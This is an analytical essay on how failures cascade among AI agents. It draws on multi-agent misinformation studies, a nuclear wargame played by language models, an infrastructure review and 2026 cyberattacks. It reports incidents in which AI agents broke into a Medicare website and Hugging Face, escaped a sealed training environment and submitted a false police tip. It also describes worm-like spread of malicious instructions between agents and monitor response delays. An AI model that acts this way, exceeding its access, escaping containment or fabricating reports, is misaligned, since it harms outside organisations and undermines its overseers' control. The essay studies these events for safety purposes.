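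*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tests whether one false statement can become the agreed view of a whole group of AI agents. In most settings, a false statement inserted plainly had almost no effect. The agents were far more likely to accept it when it looked like something a colleague in that role would normally say. A false statement also did more damage if it started with an agent at the centre of the network, and it became harder to correct the longer the other agents had been building on it.

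The paper fits these results to a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. A false claim grows at first if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is how readily an agent picks up the claim from one neighbour in a round of messages, and δ is how readily an agent that believes the claim drops it. The term ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent hears from the same number of others, ρ(A) is that number.

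Suppose there are six agents, β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3:

| How the six agents are connected | ρ(A) | β × ρ(A) | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a ring, each linked to two neighbours | 2 | 0.20 | Fades |
| Five agents each linked only to a sixth | 2.2 | 0.22 | Fades |
| All linked to each other | 5 | 0.50 | Spreads |

Dividing β × ρ(A) by δ gives something close to a branching ratio, which is 0.67 for the ring and 1.67 for the fully linked group. The starting point also matters. In the second row, a claim that starts with the central agent can reach five others in the next round, and an average of 0.5 agents will accept it. If it starts with one of those five, the average is 0.1.

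Fewer links do not always make a group safer, because an agent that knows the right answer needs links to tell the others. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which moderately sparse networks held back errors while still passing on useful information. The paper also points out that if each agent has a fixed amount of influence, extra links only divide that influence among more agents. Under that condition, β in the example's fully linked group would fall from 0.1 to 0.04, and the false claim would fade there too.

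*From Spark to Fire* also reports that detecting a false claim did not reliably stop it unless the system isolated the affected agents or undid the work that relied on it. In deployed systems, a monitor that only raises an alarm would therefore leave most of the containment to someone else.

All these groups were small. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses six agents, running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen3.8-Max, which exchange messages for five rounds. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses chains of two or three agents in its 500 main runs. In one condition of *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* where the agents were left undisturbed, they were right 98.6% of the time. The experiments therefore measure what happens after an error appears, and give little idea of how often a serious error would arise by itself.

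In September 2026 OpenAI described a more worrying kind of spread, in which an agent that received a malicious instruction repeated it in its output and other agents that read the output did the same, as a computer worm copies itself between machines. According to a report in a Chinese business newspaper, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), this happened only in simulated environments, and OpenAI had seen no effect in the real world. Whether the branching ratio would exceed 1 among the agents that companies use depends on how many of them read each other's output, which nobody outside those companies can easily count.

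### A nuclear crisis between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied escalation by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, so Payne could track how far each side escalated from turn to turn. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

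At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Full strategic attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave its opponent everything it wanted, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down.

GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a known deadline. A similar effect could make a real crisis more dangerous if one government believed it had only days before a rival gained a decisive advantage.

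Every game began in a crisis between nuclear powers, and such a crisis may be very unlikely, so the 95% figure is not the chance that AI advisers would cause a nuclear war. A different scenario or list of actions could also have produced a different figure. No people played the same games for comparison, so the result can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been.

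In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how teams of national security experts and simulated teams of language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on a good deal but differed in many of the specific actions they chose. The experts knew the crisis was fictional, so they might act differently in a real one.

A simulation leaves out most of what would slow or speed a cascade in society. Real leaders have allies, voters and generals who may refuse an order, and can telephone the other side. They may also be tired, frightened or badly informed. In the experiments with cooperating agents, too, nobody outside the group noticed the wrong answer, and no customer complained. These studies are good evidence that a mechanism can work, but they don't show how often it would work among people who have other sources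 of information and can refuse to go along.

### AI in critical infrastructure

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, looked for evidence from real infrastructure. Their paper, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviews research on the most capable AI systems in energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance. They screened 250 sources published up to January 2026, kept 226, and sorted them by the part of the problem they addressed, though a source could count under several headings.

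| Subject | Sources |
|---|---|
| New abilities for attackers and defenders | 157 |
| Ways for attackers to get in, such as corrupted training data | 65 |
| People losing effective control of decisions | 40 |
| Organisations' ability to respond | 35 |
| Failures spreading from one system to another | 23 |

Only about one source in ten addressed spreading failures, the subject that matters most for cascades. Thapa and colleagues call this evidence "comparatively sparse" and attribute that to the difficulty of observing and confirming such failures. They also warn that the counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often it happens. The small number of papers could mean that spreading failures are rare, that companies keep them quiet, or that investigators seldom trace a failure beyond one organisation.

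The review gives a hypothetical example of how AI could help a failure spread through an electricity grid. An attacker corrupts a source of documents that an AI assistant consults. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a wrong but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which slows the repair. Every step is believable, and some resemble what happened in Ohio in 2003, but no such event has been recorded there.

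Thapa and colleagues also criticise how researchers test defences. A typical study measures how accurately a program detects an attack, but what matters to an operator is how long the trouble lasts before somebody contains it. That time includes reading the alert, deciding what to do and getting permission, so a detector that works in one second is of little use if permission takes an hour.

With so few observations, some researchers turn to scenarios. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagined AI agents trading power on a future electricity grid, and others helping to run a welfare system. In the first scenario, the trading agents might all follow each other and make prices swing, as traders might in financial markets. Such scenarios can help researchers decide what to look for, but they aren't evidence that it is happening. Darius and colleagues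 say research on these risks is only beginning.

### What drove the autumn's cyberattacks

The CSIRO review's search ended before the events of 2026, which included a sharp rise in cyberattacks by people using AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dates the rise to September, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency didn't say how large the increase was.

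Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or under 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number of reports may exaggerate the number of attacks, because one breach at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

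The rise in cyberattacks in Britain took time to become visible. Martin (2026) reported on 22 September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The same was true on 3 November, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise had begun in September, so anyone who had looked for a cascade in October and found nothing would have been reassured too early.

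Officials explained that attackers had combined automated hacking tools, originally made for authorised security testing, with cheap AI models that anyone can download or with illegally resold access to better ones. The tools exploited known kinds of weakness, but they searched faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. The NCSC thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

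The most prominent tool was Artex. Criminals and state-sponsored groups both used it, and it was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. This resembles the earlier hypothetical case of a new hacking tool that makes separate attacks look like a cascade. Many of the autumn's attacks may share Artex as a cause without having triggered each other.

There is better evidence that one step leads to another within a single attack. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reported that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold in a network from which people or AI agents could continue. This is a cascade in the strict sense, because the first break-in makes the next step possible. The NCSC did not describe a cascade that spread between organisations and grew as it spread.

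Criminals began using AI agents more after a series of accidents between June and September, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into real computer systems during tests or training. This order alone doesn't show that the accidents led to the attacks. The officials' explanation doesn't mention the accidents, the criminals had their own tools, and growing AI ability could explain both the accidents and the attacks. News of the accidents might have encouraged some attackers, but no one has yet found evidence of that.

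### Two incidents that came to light late

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards, and somebody had asked it to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released by the Australian government to reconstruct what followed.

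| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
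| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard about it | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It did not know what its agent had done for nearly eight weeks, then waited another four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. It sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. The agency was not quick either. It did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

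The direct damage seems to have been small. The agent read program files and settings and retrieved some unpublished data. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records or kept its access. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better.

The documents support one causal link between incidents, in which a later breach led to the discovery of an earlier one. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That led OpenAI to search through billions of earlier runs, and it found the Medicare breach from June. Nothing suggests that the June breach caused the July one, although OpenAI had trained the agents in both and they may have shared a flaw.

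A late report can add to the danger even if it doesn't cause a second event. The weakness in the Medicare site existed before the agent found it and remained for at least another 88 days. If other intruders would find such a weakness at a rate of 10% a year, the chance that one did so in 88 days is 2.4%. The chance would have been 0.3% if OpenAI had noticed at once and the agency had fixed the site within 12 days. OpenAI might also have improved its controls before July if it had discovered in June that its agents would break into outside systems.

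The second case was in Philadelphia. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026) describes how, in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information to a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The police system had marked the message as spam, so the false tip went no further, and the two-month delay appears to have done no further harm. If detectives had followed the tip, they might have questioned an innocent person and neglected a real lead. With a more convincing tip, the same delay could have been very damaging, because investigators would have been building on false information all that time, like the agents in *From Spark to Fire*.

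The victims in both of these incidents noticed nothing unusual until the AI company told them, whereas a bank run or a blackout is obvious to the people who suffer it. 北京商报 reports the same of two companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered during security tests. Victims can't begin to recover until they know they have been harmed, so recovery from such incidents can't start before the developer's own monitoring detects them.

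### Pauses and restrictions

Some of the companies' responses may have interrupted a chain. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing part of its training of new models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety, after an unreleased model had escaped its sealed environment.

Despite the improvements OpenAI had made after the attack on Hugging Face, on 20 September an agent assigned to identify the author of some blog posts found a gap in the controls on its training environment and used it to question an outside chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company then paused again to improve its security. The pause lasted until 1 October and covered training, evaluation and some internal use of the newest models, but not ChatGPT or anything else customers were using.

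The September incident is the best documented example of how long a response takes. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and it reached a human reviewer three minutes later. The emergency plan required the training run to stop automatically, but it did not. The Beijing journalist 罗 (2026) reported in *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* that the staff were confused about whether to halt the run, and that somebody shut it down by hand after two and a half hours. The monitoring had also missed some earlier attempts because one part of it did not cover this environment.

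Detection was quick, and nearly all the delay came afterwards, which is the gap the CSIRO review criticizes. OpenAI has since disconnected its most advanced training from the internet and can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the staff again took two hours to decide to give that order, the faster mechanism would shorten the whole response only slightly. An automatic halt would save more time, although it would also stop some harmless runs.

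Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers from products to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training. In October, it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including the Philadelphia police site. It announced the suspension in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

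Cutting the internet connection during a test removes one way the test can harm outsiders, whatever the model is trying to do. It may also make the test less informative, because a model that will later work on the open internet could behave differently there. Its developer would then discover the difference after customers had started using the model, instead of during testing.

### Did the early incidents make later ones less likely?

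These incidents offer some support for the view that harm prompts repair. They were limited, institutions survived them intact, and the companies responded within weeks. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the June breach but 15 minutes to detect the September one, which it also considered less serious than the earlier incidents.

That is good evidence that incidents lead to changes and some evidence that they lead to faster detection, but not evidence that the next incident has become less likely. The September escape happened after the first round of improvements, and two incidents are far too few to establish a trend. The comparison between 54 days and 15 minutes is also somewhat unfair, since the September incident may have been easier for OpenAI to spot. Some earlier attempts in the same environment went unflagged until people looked back.

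The absence of training accidents between 20 September and 1 October is not evidence that the controls had improved, because training was paused and a model that isn't running cannot escape. Assessing the changes requires comparing the hazard rate after training resumed with what it would have been without them.

Counting published incidents doesn't show how often incidents happen. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) put the number of published cases at 19, most of them from May or June. The count may be lower for later months because some of those incidents had not yet been discovered. Suppose incidents happen at a steady 10 a month, and the company takes an average of 60 days to discover each one. It will have found about 86% of those from four months ago but only 39% of those from one month ago. A chart of known incidents by the month they happened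 would then show a drop of more than half, even though the actual rate was constant.

The number of known incidents can also rise when a company's models are behaving better than before, because the company has started searching old records or because the models are being used more. If OpenAI's agents had 10 incidents in a million tasks before a change and 20 in four million afterwards, the count would have doubled while the rate halved.

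A fair comparison would count incidents per task, use the same detection method before and after the change, and allow time for late discoveries. It would also need a group without the change, because models become more capable every few months, and a more capable model may find more ways out. A developer could introduce a new control in a randomly chosen half of its training environments first and compare the two halves for several weeks. If leaving the other half unprotected seemed too risky, the developer could run the comparison inside sealed environments with imitation websites, where an escape would harm nobody.

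Serious incidents are so rare that even this might not settle the question. Suppose a developer expects 10 in a period and sees only 5. If the rate had not changed, the developer would still see 5 or fewer about one time in 15. Blocked attempts are more common than successful escapes, so counting them would settle the question sooner, as long as the model did not learn to make attempts that the monitor could not detect.

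Even a well-run comparison inside one company would cover only that company's agents, so it would not show whether OpenAI's accidents made Google or Meta more careful, or whether the pauses affected the criminals using Artex, whose models no company could switch off. To find out whether an early incident makes everyone safer, investigators would need the same records from many developers, including those that had no incident and changed nothing. New York's and California's new laws on reporting serious incidents could supply some of those records, but to calculate incident rates, investigators would also need the number of tasks the agents performed, which companies rarely publish.
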